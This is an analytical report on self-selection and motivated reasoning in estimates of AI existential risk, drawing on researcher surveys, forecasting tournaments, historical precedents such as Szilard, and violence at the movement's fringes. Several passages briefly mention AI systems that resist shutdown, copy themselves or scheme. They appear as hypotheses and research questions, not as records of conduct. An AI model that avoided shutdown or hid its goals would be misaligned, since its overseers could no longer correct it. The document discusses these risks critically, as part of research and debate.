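Torres worries that people who expect either utopia or extinction could justify almost anything. A few people at the edges of these communities have turned to violence or abuse. The most extreme case is the Zizians, a tiny group that broke away from the Bay Area rationalists. Journalists and prosecutors have linked the group to six deaths since 2022, including that of a US Border Patrol agent in January 2025. Its members combined fears about AI with militant veganism and their own psychological theories, and they were hostile to mainstream rationalists. In 2019 police arrested four of them for blockading a retreat held by a rationalist charity. In 2021 a former member of Leverage Research, a non-profit whose staff practised intensive psychological exercises on each other, described serious psychological harm there.

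The attack on Altman's home in April 2026 was more directly connected to AI risk. Police allege that a 20-year-old Texan threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate and then threatened to burn down OpenAI's headquarters. Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026) reports that, according to court documents, he had written about "our impending extinction". Nobody was hurt, but prosecutors charged him with attempted murder, as Bloomberg's *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder of Sam Altman* (2026) reported. He had cited Yudkowsky as an influence, and his parents and lawyer say he has a history of mental illness.

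Safety advocates overwhelmingly condemned the attack, according to Religion News Service. Yudkowsky said that "only law can prevent extinction". PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI development, said that the suspect had no role in the group and that it strictly limits itself to nonviolent protest. He had joined its online forum about two years earlier and posted about 34 messages, none of which explicitly called for violence, according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026) reports that the forum banned his account after the attack.

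Andreessen nevertheless blamed an "apocalypse cult". One suspect and one breakaway group are no basis for calling thousands of people violent, especially when many of them condemned the attack. But it is fair to ask prominent people who predict imminent extinction to say plainly, and often, that their prediction doesn't justify violence.

### The physicists who were right

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, had unusually good grounds for thinking he was important. In 1933, as a refugee in London, he realised that if one neutron could make an atom release two more, the reaction could spread from atom to atom and release enormous energy. He patented the idea and assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. German chemists split uranium in December 1938, and within about three months Szilard and Walter Zinn had shown at Columbia University that uranium gives off extra neutrons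 when it splits. A bomb now looked possible, and few people outside nuclear physics knew it.

Szilard had influence because he acted before governments did. He asked other physicists to stop publishing on chain reactions, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris kept publishing. In the summer of 1939 he helped write the letter in which Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about the bomb. Roosevelt set up a committee, which initially provided $6,000 for experiments. The American effort grew large only after British scientists concluded in 1941 that a bomb was feasible, following calculations by two other refugees, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls. Szilard probably made the project happen sooner, but others were close behind him.

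Szilard may have had more effect by pressing Enrico Fermi in 1940 not to publish measurements showing that pure graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists, misled by a faulty measurement of their own, turned to heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much this slowed them.

Once the state took over, Szilard could do little. By the spring of 1945 Germany was beaten, and he wanted to stop the bomb being used on Japan. He took his concerns to James Byrnes, soon to become secretary of state, who was unimpressed. In July he and 69 colleagues signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused detailed, public surrender terms. It didn't reach Truman before Hiroshima was bombed. Oppenheimer, Fermi and two others, who had better access, had said in June that they saw no acceptable alternative to military use, while admitting that scientists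 had "no claim to special competence" in the political questions. After the war, scientists' lobbying helped put American atomic energy under civilian control, but the international control many of them wanted never came.

The physicists were also wrong about the threat that had led many of them to join the project. They feared a German bomb, but by 1942 Germany had given up on building one during the war. Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos when it became clear in late 1944 that there was no race, and he is the only scientist known to have left the project on moral grounds.

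Szilard's case shows that a small group can correctly recognise that it is unusually placed. But he had an experiment that other physicists could repeat within weeks, and nobody has a comparable experiment showing that superintelligence would kill us. His case also suggests that people who understand a technology early can influence whether and when work on it starts, but have much less influence over how governments use it. If the American government takes charge of superintelligence, as Aschenbrenner expects, the few hundred people he describes may, like Szilard, end up petitioning the government over its use.

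### Inside a weapons laboratory

After the war, people could make a career of protecting the world with nuclear weapons. In *Nuclear Rites*, the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson studied the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, which designed the neutron bomb. He had been an anti-nuclear protester, and some of what he found surprised him. Many of the scientists were Christians who believed deeply that their work was moral, and a number were liberals who had opposed the Vietnam War. According to MIT News, the scientists didn't fear the weapons they made.

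Gusterson traces part of this confidence to the way the laboratory absorbed new staff. Secrecy cut them off from outsiders, including their families. One wife learned what her husband's project was only when she sat in on his interview for the book. Nuclear tests then served as rites of passage, and each success strengthened the scientists' belief that competent people could control nuclear weapons. A review in MIT Technology Review explains that this sense of mastery carried over to deterrence, the policy of preventing war by threatening to retaliate.

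But a test shows only that a bomb explodes when it should, not how frightened leaders will behave in a crisis. The absence of nuclear war since 1945 doesn't prove that deterrence is reliable either. If deterrence had a 1 per cent chance of failing each year, it would still have about a 45 per cent chance of lasting 80 years.

AI developers could make the same mistake. A team that releases one model after another without disaster learns something about those models, but this record doesn't show that the team could control a far more capable system, or that the world is safer because their company is competing to build AI.

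The evidence from Livermore is limited. Secrecy forced Gusterson to rely on interviews, as Danny Reviews' *Nuclear Rites* notes, and people who face protesters at the gate have a reason to describe their work as moral. He also quotes Donald King, an administrator who quit and joined the anti-nuclear movement. In a passage reproduced by the Los Alamos Study Group, a disarmament organisation, King says most employees took the job because they needed work and the pay was good, and gave little thought to its morality. Sun likewise found that money was a common motive among AI researchers. Unlike Livermore's scientists, many AI developers say openly that they fear what they are making.

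### Which precedent applies?

A reference class is a set of past cases used to estimate how likely a new one is. If we class AI warnings with religious prophecies of doom, every earlier case was false. Just Tech's *The AI Apocalypse* takes this approach. It lists dates on which people expected the world to end, and argues from them that AI warnings should matter less for policy.

If we class warnings about AI with scientists' earlier warnings about dangerous technologies, the record is mixed. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland correctly warned that gases used in spray cans could destroy the ozone layer. That year, leading biologists also called for a pause on some gene-splicing experiments, but the epidemics people feared have not happened. In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler warned that self-replicating molecular machines could overrun the living world. Many early transhumanists expected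 such machines within decades, but nobody has built one. These examples are hand-picked, as is Szilard.

People who choose a reference class usually know in advance which conclusion it will support. The comparison is more convincing if they set the rule for membership before looking at the outcomes, and if the cases share whatever made the earlier predictions succeed or fail. Martin's prophecy failed because it relied on supposed messages from aliens, which are not evidence about floods. Warnings about AI rely on arguments and experiments that other people can check, so her failure is very weak evidence against them.

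The list of failed apocalyptic predictions is also biased, because nobody would be left to add a correct prediction of human extinction. The list would look the same to us whether extinction warnings were always wrong or only wrong so far. Warnings of smaller disasters are a fairer test, since people survive to record the ones that come true.

An apocalyptic tone is only weak evidence against a warning, because a true warning of extinction would also sound urgent and would probably come from a few people who noticed early. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 per cent of false warnings and 40 per cent of true ones sound apocalyptic. Someone who gave a warning a 10 per cent chance of being true should lower that to about 5 per cent on noticing its tone, which is still a much higher risk of death than most people would accept on a flight.

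Outsiders can learn more from features that a group giving a true warning wouldn't need, such as a leader nobody may contradict, punishment for leaving, or failed predictions that members quietly rewrite. On the first two, the mainstream AI communities don't look much like a sect. Their members criticise Yudkowsky and Amodei in public, and people regularly move between safety organisations and AI companies without losing their friends. Brennan told Religion News Service about going to parties where half the guests think the other half are driving humanity to extinction.

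## How does self-selection shape estimates of AI risk?

Self-selection can give a group unusual views without a domineering leader or any punishment for leaving, because its members agreed before they joined. The people who know the arguments about AI risk best are mostly people who found them convincing, so their estimates could be too high even if none of them exaggerates.

### A model in which nobody reasons badly

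Suppose today's evidence best supports a 5 per cent risk of existential catastrophe from AI. Nobody can see this figure directly. Each person honestly estimates it from part of the evidence, and their estimate may be too high or too low.

We can measure these errors in log-odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it won't happen, so a 5 per cent risk has odds of 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or 1 to 19. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. The scale suits small risks because a rise from 1 to 2 per cent is about as large in log-odds as a rise from 10 to 18 per cent.

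Let the estimates form a bell curve around 5 per cent, with a standard deviation of 1.5 in log-odds. About two-thirds of people then put the risk between 1 and 19 per cent. Now suppose that everyone who puts it above 10 per cent joins the field, and nobody else does. The threshold for joining is half a standard deviation above the centre:

(log-odds of 10% − log-odds of 5%) ÷ 1.5 = (−2.20 + 2.94) ÷ 1.5 ≈ 0.5

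About 31 per cent of people are above that point, and they join. Their median estimate is about 19 per cent, nearly four times the best-supported figure. The median among people who stay out is just under 3 per cent. Both medians are wrong, one too high and the other too low, even though everyone reasoned as well as their evidence allowed.

Suppose people join a group only if they put the risk from AI above 10 per cent. Each member will find that every colleague agrees the risk is that high, but this is no reason for confidence, because the agreement results from who joined. Similarly, the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

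The model assumes that people's errors are independent. If everyone has read the same misleading essay, the whole curve shifts and even the average is wrong. It also assumes that people join only because of their estimate, but people also join for the pay, the company or the intellectual puzzle, which would make the field less extreme. Finally, it assumes that nobody corrects for selection. Someone who understood the model would move their estimate towards the average of everyone who had considered the question, including those who didn't join.

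The size of the gap depends on how much people disagree and how worried they must be to join:

| Standard deviation (log-odds) | People join if they put the risk above | Share who join | Joiners' median | Others' median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 10% | 31% | 19% | 3% |
| 1.5 | 20% | 15% | 31% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 7% | 12% | 5% |

Self-selection has little effect on a group's estimates when good evidence keeps people's estimates close together, as Szilard's repeatable experiment did for physicists in 1939. Estimates of AI risk range from under 1 per cent to 99 per cent even among well-known AI researchers, so self-selection could have a large effect on a group's estimates.

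### What if the people who join know more?

The same medians could arise in another way. Suppose the full evidence supports 19 per cent, and the people who join are the ones who have studied it. The others have a median of 3 per cent because they have heard little beyond jokes about killer robots. The members' median is now correct, and averaging everyone's estimates, which gave the correct answer before, gives a figure that is much too low.

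A single survey can't tell these two versions apart, but they predict different changes as people learn more. If members are more worried only because they overestimate the risk, they should become less worried as they study it. Halving every member's error would cut their median estimate from 19 to about 10 per cent, and nearly half of them would no longer be worried enough to join. If members are better informed, outsiders should become more worried as they study. Both versions could also be partly true, in which case the two groups' estimates should move towards each other.

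Real estimates show a similar gap. The 59 people who published their answers from the 2026 summit gave a median probability of 25 per cent for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause. Researchers in the wider field of AI give about 5 per cent for a similar outcome from AI.

### What AI researchers in general say

That 5 per cent comes from a series of surveys led by Katja Grace. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the latest wave with published results. In October 2023 they emailed everyone they could reach who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022, offering $50 for a reply. Of the 18,459 people with working addresses, 2,778 (15 per cent) responded.

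The survey's respondents were asked to suppose that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that the long-run result would be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The mean was 9 per cent, and 38 per cent of respondents gave at least 10 per cent. The median answers to three differently worded questions about extinction or permanent disempowerment were 5 or 10 per cent.

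Grace's organisation has ties to the safety community, and Open Philanthropy helped pay for the survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports critics' objections to these surveys and their links to effective altruism. Self-selection may again be a problem, because researchers who fear AI may be keener to answer questions about it.

To limit self-selection, the survey team described the topic in the invitation only as "the future of AI progress". Of those who began the survey, 95 per cent finished it, so few people can have quit on reaching the questions about extinction. In 2022 the team also tried invitations with different logos, including that of Yudkowsky's institute. This made no systematic difference to response rates, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods.

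Grace and colleagues also looked up public information about 369 people who had replied and 589 who hadn't. People working in industry were only 61 per cent as common among those who replied as among those who hadn't, and widely cited authors were less likely to answer. But neither group's views on very bad outcomes differed much from everyone else's. People in Asia also replied slightly less often. Respondents who had studied there gave a higher median risk of extinction or disempowerment, 10 per cent, so correcting for the lower response rate would raise the overall figure.

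The best check for self-selection is to look at respondents who had hardly thought about the issue, since worry about AI is unlikely to have drawn them to the survey. Among those who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, the median estimate of the risk of extinction or disempowerment was still 5 per cent. Only about 10 per cent of all respondents said they had thought about the subject a great deal.

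We don't know what the 85 per cent who didn't reply believe, but we can calculate how much a given response bias would change the result. If people who put the risk at 10 per cent or more were twice as likely to reply as everyone else, their share of everyone invited would be about 23 per cent instead of 38. For their share to be only 10 per cent, they would have to be more than five times as likely to reply. A bias that large seems implausible because the invitation didn't mention risk.

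The direct way to check a survey for self-selection is to press some of the people who didn't reply. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) describes how Müller and Bostrom tried this after their survey of 2012 and 2013. They sent personal emails to 28 randomly chosen non-respondents and got three more answers. All three expected human-level AI earlier than the average for their group, so there was no sign that the sceptics had stayed silent, but three answers are too few to show much. One researcher had refused with the words, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire," so some sceptics clearly do select themselves out, though nobody knows how many.

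### Why only 3 per cent name extinction

A larger survey, reported in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), seems to contradict these results. In June and July 2024, the team invited 99,516 AI preprint authors to take part, without offering payment. They analysed 4,260 completed surveys, from about 4 per cent of those invited. One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Respondents answered in their own words, and the team sorted the answers by hand into about 50 categories.

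Only 3.4 per cent named existential risk. Malicious use came first, at 10.6 per cent, followed by misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs. "Alignment and control" was a separate category, at 4 per cent, and there were smaller ones for advanced AI and disempowerment. Together with existential risk, these three categories add up to about 10 per cent at most.

This is good evidence that the safety community's main fear is a minority concern among AI researchers, but poor evidence of how likely those researchers think a catastrophe is. Someone can give extinction a 5 per cent chance and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. Grace and colleagues found much the same thing when they asked about concern instead of probability. The spread of false information worried more people than any of the other ten problems listed, and 86 per cent said it deserved substantial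 or extreme concern.

O'Donovan and colleagues accept that people who answer such surveys probably aren't perfectly representative, but they report no comparison with those who didn't answer. A survey about regulation and responsibility, from a university department that studies technology and society, might attract researchers who care most about present harms. The O'Donovan survey therefore can't show that the earlier one was biased, but it does show how much the answers depend on the question. The same researchers could be reported as fearing extinction or as not worrying about it, depending on what they were asked.

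### Does knowledge produce concern, or concern knowledge?

If sceptics are less worried only because they know less, selection would be a poor reason to discount the safety community. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) tested how much AI experts know about the safety community's ideas. He emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors from a leading machine learning conference, and 111 took part. About two-thirds of the participants were academics and 9 per cent were safety researchers, most of whom came from the fellowship that funded the study.

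Many experts didn't know basic AI safety terms. For example, 63 per cent had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. It is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as avoiding being switched off. Experts who knew less about the idea tended to agree more that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23) and accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in their answers.

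Among people who knew about "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15 per cent agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41 per cent of the rest.

Field thinks some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. This is plausible for the off switch, because someone who has never considered that a capable system might resist being turned off is missing an argument. If he is right, many sceptics would become more worried after reading more of the research.

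But people who are worried about AI risk also have more reason to read about it, and people who think the subject is silly are unlikely to learn its terms. The same correlation would probably appear in astrology, where believers are more likely to know what a "trine" is, and in immunology, where people who understand vaccines are more likely to trust them. The knowledgeable people are wrong about astrology and right about vaccines, so the correlation doesn't show whether the people worried about AI are right. The more concerned participants also knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning, so a sceptic could make Field's argument in reverse.

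Field's study also included an experiment. He randomly gave participants one of four short readings, including an extract from *Situational Awareness* and a news article that didn't mention existential risk, and asked for their views before and after. Their views barely changed, and the changes were too small to distinguish from chance. This is weak evidence against the idea that sceptics would change their minds if they heard the arguments, because each reading took under five minutes and only 87 people reached the final part of the survey.

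The survey of AI authors gives a rough idea of how much thinking about AI risk affects estimates of it. The median risk of extinction or disempowerment was 5 per cent among people who had thought little about the subject and 9 per cent among those who had thought about it a lot. Grace and colleagues concede that people may think about it because they are worried. But even if thinking about it caused the whole difference, it would only double the odds, from about 1:19 to about 1:10. The summit's 25 per cent is equivalent to odds of 1:3. The comparison is loose because the questions differed and the surveys were more than two years apart, but it suggests that something besides having thought about the subject separates leaders of the safety community from other well-informed researchers.

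People may be drawn to AI safety partly because they expect AI to improve quickly. The summit's respondents gave a median date of 2033 for an even chance of AI that could do over 90 per cent of today's jobs, while AI authors surveyed in 2023 expected machines to reach a somewhat higher standard by 2047. Part of that difference arises because AI progressed quickly between the two surveys. But beliefs about the speed of progress strongly affect beliefs about danger. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 2 per cent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing over a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress was slow until 2030, and 10 per cent if it was rapid. The safety field could therefore seem to have attracted pessimists when it had actually attracted people who expect rapid progress.

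### People who never arrive, and people who leave

Selection affects sceptics as well. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1 per cent has little reason to read hundreds of pages about it, and even less to spend a year writing a careful rebuttal. An outsider who reads the technical literature on existential risk will therefore find far more detailed arguments for concern than against it, and could mistake the lack of rebuttals for agreement. For the same reason, many people with low estimates are reporting a first impression they never checked.

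Sceptics who speak up are also self-selected. Suppose that, in the model, people who put the risk below 1 per cent become public critics of the safety community. They make up about 14 per cent of the population, and their median estimate is about 0.6 per cent. The public debate would then be between a safety community at 19 per cent and critics at 0.6 per cent. More than half of the population, with estimates between 1 and 10 per cent, would take no part, although their estimates are closest to the best-supported figure.

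AI researchers as a whole are also self-selected. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. This could bias the surveys' estimates of risk in either direction. People who expect AI to become very powerful have more reason to fear it, but people who thought it was likely to kill everyone would probably have chosen another career.

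In the 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters put the risk from AI far lower than AI experts did. Some readers concluded that the experts were worried because only worried people become experts. A participant in a forum discussion replied that self-selection could also have lowered the superforecasters' estimates, because good forecasters who became alarmed might have gone to work on AI safety, and those who remained would be less worried.

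The most worried forecasters must sometimes leave forecasting groups, but this can't explain a very large gap in estimates. If the most worried tenth left a group whose median was 5 per cent, the median of those remaining would be about 4 per cent. Even if the most worried half left, it would only fall to about 2 per cent. The remaining superforecasters also don't seem inclined to dismiss AI. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, the median superforecaster gave it a 70 per cent chance, higher than the experts' 62 per cent. Superforecasters seem to disagree with the safety community mainly about how likely a disaster is to lead to human extinction.

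AI companies lose some of their most worried staff, including several who resigned publicly. If a company started with the model's spread of opinion and everyone who put the risk above 20 per cent left, the median estimate among the remaining staff would fall only from 5 to 4 per cent, which would barely show in a staff survey. But nobody would be left to argue in meetings that the risk was 30 per cent, and the company's later assurances would come only from people who had been willing to stay.

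Companies also attract worried people. Researchers told Sun they had joined to make AI go better. The available data show no large overall difference between companies and universities in views on AI risk. In the AI authors' survey, respondents from industry and academia both gave a median of 5 per cent for extinction or disempowerment. O'Donovan and colleagues did find that researchers in firms were more likely to say the public worries too much about AI. But "industry" in these surveys covers far more than the few companies training the most capable models, so departures from those companies could greatly change the views held there without changing the survey totals.

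### Separating selection from persuasion

To find out how much of the safety community's worry comes from selection, researchers would need to know what its members thought before they joined. They could ask several thousand computer science students for their p(doom), then ask again every year, whatever careers the students chose. If selection explains the gap, the students who later joined the field would have been more worried from the start. If persuasion explains it, they would have started out about as worried as the other students and become more worried after they got involved.

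No known study has followed people into the field in this way. Even projects designed to compare the two sides can be affected by selection. In one adversarial collaboration, the organisers found the participants who were concerned about AI risk through referrals.

The closest evidence comes from a single talk at Harvard in March 2026 about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Soares and Yudkowsky. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026). About 180 people attended, and 89 answered the survey both before and after the talk. They estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded.

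Before Soares's talk, the audience's average answer was 50.5 per cent, while AI researchers had averaged 16 per cent on a similar question in 2023. The talk and the discussion that followed raised the audience's average to 56.9 per cent. The people who chose to attend therefore started about 34 points above the researchers, and the event added about six. Part of the 34-point gap must come from the different wording, the time between the surveys and the difference between researchers and the public, but self-selection probably still had a larger effect than the event.

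Newcomers were persuaded more often than self-described experts. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine became more worried and none became less worried. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none became more worried and two became less worried. This could mean that people learn most from their first serious exposure to an argument, or that newcomers are easier to sway with one side's best case. Kestin raised objections during the discussion, but Soares was the main speaker and an author of the study, the study had no comparison group, and nobody surveyed the audience again a month later.

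Before the talk, people who knew little about AI risk were about as worried as those who knew a lot. Selection could produce this result even if knowledge affects how worried people are. Someone who has barely heard of the issue and still goes to a talk with that title is probably more worried than most people who know as little.

Popular fellowships could provide much better evidence by choosing by lottery among applicants who narrowly qualify, then surveying the winners and losers for several years. Because chance had separated the two groups, any lasting difference in their estimates would come from what happened after the lottery. To find out whether the winners had learned something or had just absorbed their colleagues' opinions, researchers could also ask both groups to predict what AI systems will be able to do in the next year. Better information should make the winners' predictions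 more accurate, while social pressure would only make them more alike.

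## Is there evidence of motivated reasoning in estimates of AI risk?

Self-selection can leave a group with inflated estimates even if every member reasons honestly. Accusing someone of motivated reasoning means claiming that they put the risk at 20 per cent, or at 0.1 per cent, partly because that answer suits them.

People on both sides of the debate accuse each other of motivated reasoning. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks down speakers' arguments about AI risk, records six who attribute complacency to motivated reasoning, self-censorship or denial, because the risks are unsettling. Another speaker says that talk of extinction comes from men who feel that smarter machines threaten their status. Nearly everyone in the debate has some motive, so it is much easier to accuse someone of motivated reasoning than to show that a motive has changed their estimate.

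### How a wish can become a belief

*The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) is still the standard account of how wishes affect reasoning. People can't believe whatever they like, so they try to build a case that would persuade a neutral observer, but their wishes affect which memories and rules they look for. For example, students who want to do well may recall past successes more readily than failures, and work out a theory of why their personality suits academic life. People who reason this way feel objective, and don't notice that they could have built an equally good case for the opposite conclusion.

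People's need to justify their beliefs also limits motivated reasoning. Kunda writes that people believe what they want to "only to the extent that reason permits", and that they often accept unwelcome conclusions when the arguments are strong. Motivated reasoning should therefore have the most influence where there is little evidence and there are many arguments, as with the risk of extinction from AI. This applies both to researchers who want their work to matter and to sceptics who don't want to worry.

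A wish to be accurate can counteract motivated reasoning. In experiments that Kunda reviews, people who expected to justify their judgements to others relied less on first impressions, but only if they knew this before seeing the evidence. Someone who is asked to defend their p(doom) for the first time after years of reading may therefore get little benefit. Expecting to justify a judgement can even make it worse. In one study, it made people more likely to let irrelevant details change their predictions.

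In the 1970s, critics of research on motivated reasoning objected that people might draw flattering conclusions because those conclusions fit what they already believe, not because they want them to be true. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, report that psychologists still haven't solved this problem. People usually believe what they want to be true, so it is hard to tell whether the belief or the desire is affecting their judgement.

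The problem is partly mathematical. According to *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent*, in a natural model of belief, every motivated person has an unmotivated double who would hold the same beliefs after seeing any new evidence. A simple version of such a model is:

odds now = odds supported by earlier evidence × push from motive × strength of new evidence

Suppose Ann and Ben both put the risk from AI at 25 per cent, or odds of 1 to 3. Ann has no motive, and her evidence supports that estimate. Ben's evidence supports only 10 per cent, or odds of 1 to 9, but he wants the risk to be real, and this triples his odds. If a new experiment then doubles the odds, both move to 2 to 3, or 40 per cent. We can't tell which of them is motivated from how they respond to new evidence, however long we watch.

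### What would count as evidence

To tell Ann from Ben, we would need to change Ben's interests while the facts stayed the same, and see whether his estimate moved.

Researchers have looked for motivated reasoning in American courts, where each side can hire its own expert to assess an offender. *Improving Criminal Responsibility Determinations Using Structured Professional Judgment* describes work by Murrie and colleagues, who found that experts' scores tended to favour the side that had hired them. But lawyers may pick experts who already lean their way, and *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* notes that most of these studies use real cases and so can't explain the bias. In a 2013 experiment, Murrie's team avoided this problem by deceiving about 100 experts into thinking they were working for one side or the other, chosen at random. The experts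 scored the same offenders, and still tended to favour the side they thought had hired them.

No known experiment has tested for motivated reasoning in estimates of AI risk, and a crude comparison of people's interests with their estimates shows no simple pattern. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes that Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have given estimates of about 10 to 25 per cent in interviews, although all three run companies that would seem to benefit if people thought AI was safe.

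Uneven scrutiny would be weaker evidence. If a researcher checks every line of a reassuring paper but accepts an alarming one after reading the abstract, motivated reasoning may be the cause. But it is also reasonable to check surprising claims more carefully, as a physicist should when told of a perpetual motion machine.

In a 2024 study described by Hutmacher and colleagues, Celniker and Ditto tried to separate the effects of people's beliefs from those of their wishes. Participants first reported whether they thought a policy worked and whether they supported it. They then rated the methods of a made-up study, with or without knowing its results. Both their beliefs and their wishes biased their ratings. Someone could run the same test on AI researchers, using a paper on whether a model schemes and hiding the result from half of them. Even then, a critic could say that people's wishes had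 shaped their beliefs, or the reverse.

Errors that consistently lean one way would also be some evidence of motivated reasoning, though an honest mistake that everyone shares would produce the same pattern. Researchers can only find such errors in predictions they can check against outcomes, and they won't be able to check estimates of the risk of extinction by 2100 for a long time.

### Eight weeks of argument

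In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute had people who disagreed about AI risk work together to find out why, a method called adversarial collaboration. The institute reported on the project in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). The project followed the institute's 2022 tournament, where four months of discussion had barely moved either the specialists or the superforecasters, according to *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025).

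The organisers recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The concerned participants were all domain experts. The organisers found them through the effective altruism community and staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls.

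| Median answer | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI that outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

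The concerned group's odds of catastrophe fell by about a quarter, and the sceptics' odds rose by about a fifth. In log-odds, the gap shrank by only about 8 per cent, and many participants said their estimates had changed for reasons other than the arguments made during the project.

The organisers considered four explanations for the disagreement. They found moderate evidence against the idea that people hadn't engaged properly or had misunderstood each other, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. However, one reader pointed out that the sceptics' summary of the concerned position left out the first claim on the concerned group's own list, that human survival requires many things to go right, some of them unlikely.

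Different expectations about the next few years didn't explain much of the disagreement either. Participants looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers by 2030 would most change their minds. One of the best cruxes would narrow the 22.7-percentage-point gap between the groups by only about 1.2 points. Both groups cared whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI could do dangerous things such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. But the concerned group's other top questions were mostly about alignment research, while the sceptics wanted to know about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power.

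Differences in long-term expectations explained more of the disagreement. Both groups expected very capable AI this century, and their estimates of severe harm over the next thousand years were fairly close. The concerned group put most of the danger before 2100, while the sceptics spread it over the whole period. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

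The fourth explanation was that the groups had different views of the world, not just of AI. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the fact that when more intelligent species arrive, less intelligent ones often die out, as many large mammals did after humans reached their continents. This group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps.

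A reader proposed using this last difference to test for uneven scrutiny, by checking whether the concerned participants trust long arguments on most subjects or only about AI. If they trust them only about AI, they may be making an exception for an idea they are attached to, whereas trusting them on most subjects would at least be consistent, even if mistaken. The Forecasting Research Institute listed a similar question for future research. Another reader replied that the concerned side needs long arguments because it is predicting something that has never happened, while sceptics can point to history. That would explain why the arguments are long, but it doesn't make them more reliable.

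### What peers have to do with it

For both groups, one of the most informative questions about the future was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. This could mean that people hold their views to fit in, but it could also be sensible. If I think my colleagues are careful and well informed, and most of them become less worried, that is good evidence that they have learned something. We would learn more by asking whether people would give equal weight to equally capable strangers changing their minds.

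The organisers write that the lack of agreement after so much discussion raises questions about how far beliefs depend on explicit arguments, on worldviews that are hard to put into words, or on "potentially non-epistemic factors", meaning influences unrelated to evidence. They cite research on motivated reasoning, including Kunda's paper, but they didn't measure anyone's motives and don't conclude that motives caused the disagreement. They couldn't have learned whether motives caused it just by watching how the groups responded to each other's arguments, since Ann and Ben would have responded in the same way.

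The concerned group spent less than half as long on the project as the sceptics, but this doesn't necessarily count against them, because they probably knew much of the reading already. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that the sceptics may have been more conscientious, since they also met more deadlines and communicated more by email.

### Do predictions suit the person making them?

The "Maes–Garreau law" holds that people predict that exciting technologies will arrive near the end of their own lives, in time to save them from death. This theory about motives is easy to test because it implies roughly what date each person will predict.

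Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, tested whether people tend to predict that human-level AI will arrive near the end of their own lives. They used a collection of predictions going back to the 1950s, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. For 55 of these, they could estimate when the predictor would die. Only 12 of the 55 dates (22 per cent) fell within five years of the expected death. About nine or ten would have done so if the dates had been spread evenly over the 60 years around each person's death, so the theory gets almost no support. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* compared predictors' ages with how long they expected to wait for AI. If the theory were right, older people should expect a much shorter wait, but the correlation was −0.017, which is practically zero.

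This is decent evidence against one kind of wishful thinking. But human-level AI wouldn't necessarily save anyone from death, and AI Impacts notes that the law may hold better for technologies that would, such as copying a mind onto a computer. The computer scientist Pattie Maes reportedly found that such predictions fit the law closely, but nobody kept the data. The test is also of little use for judging the safety community, because someone who expects AI to kill them has no reason to hope it arrives in their lifetime. To feel pivotal, they would need AI to arrive late enough for their work to help but soon enough for the work to be urgent.

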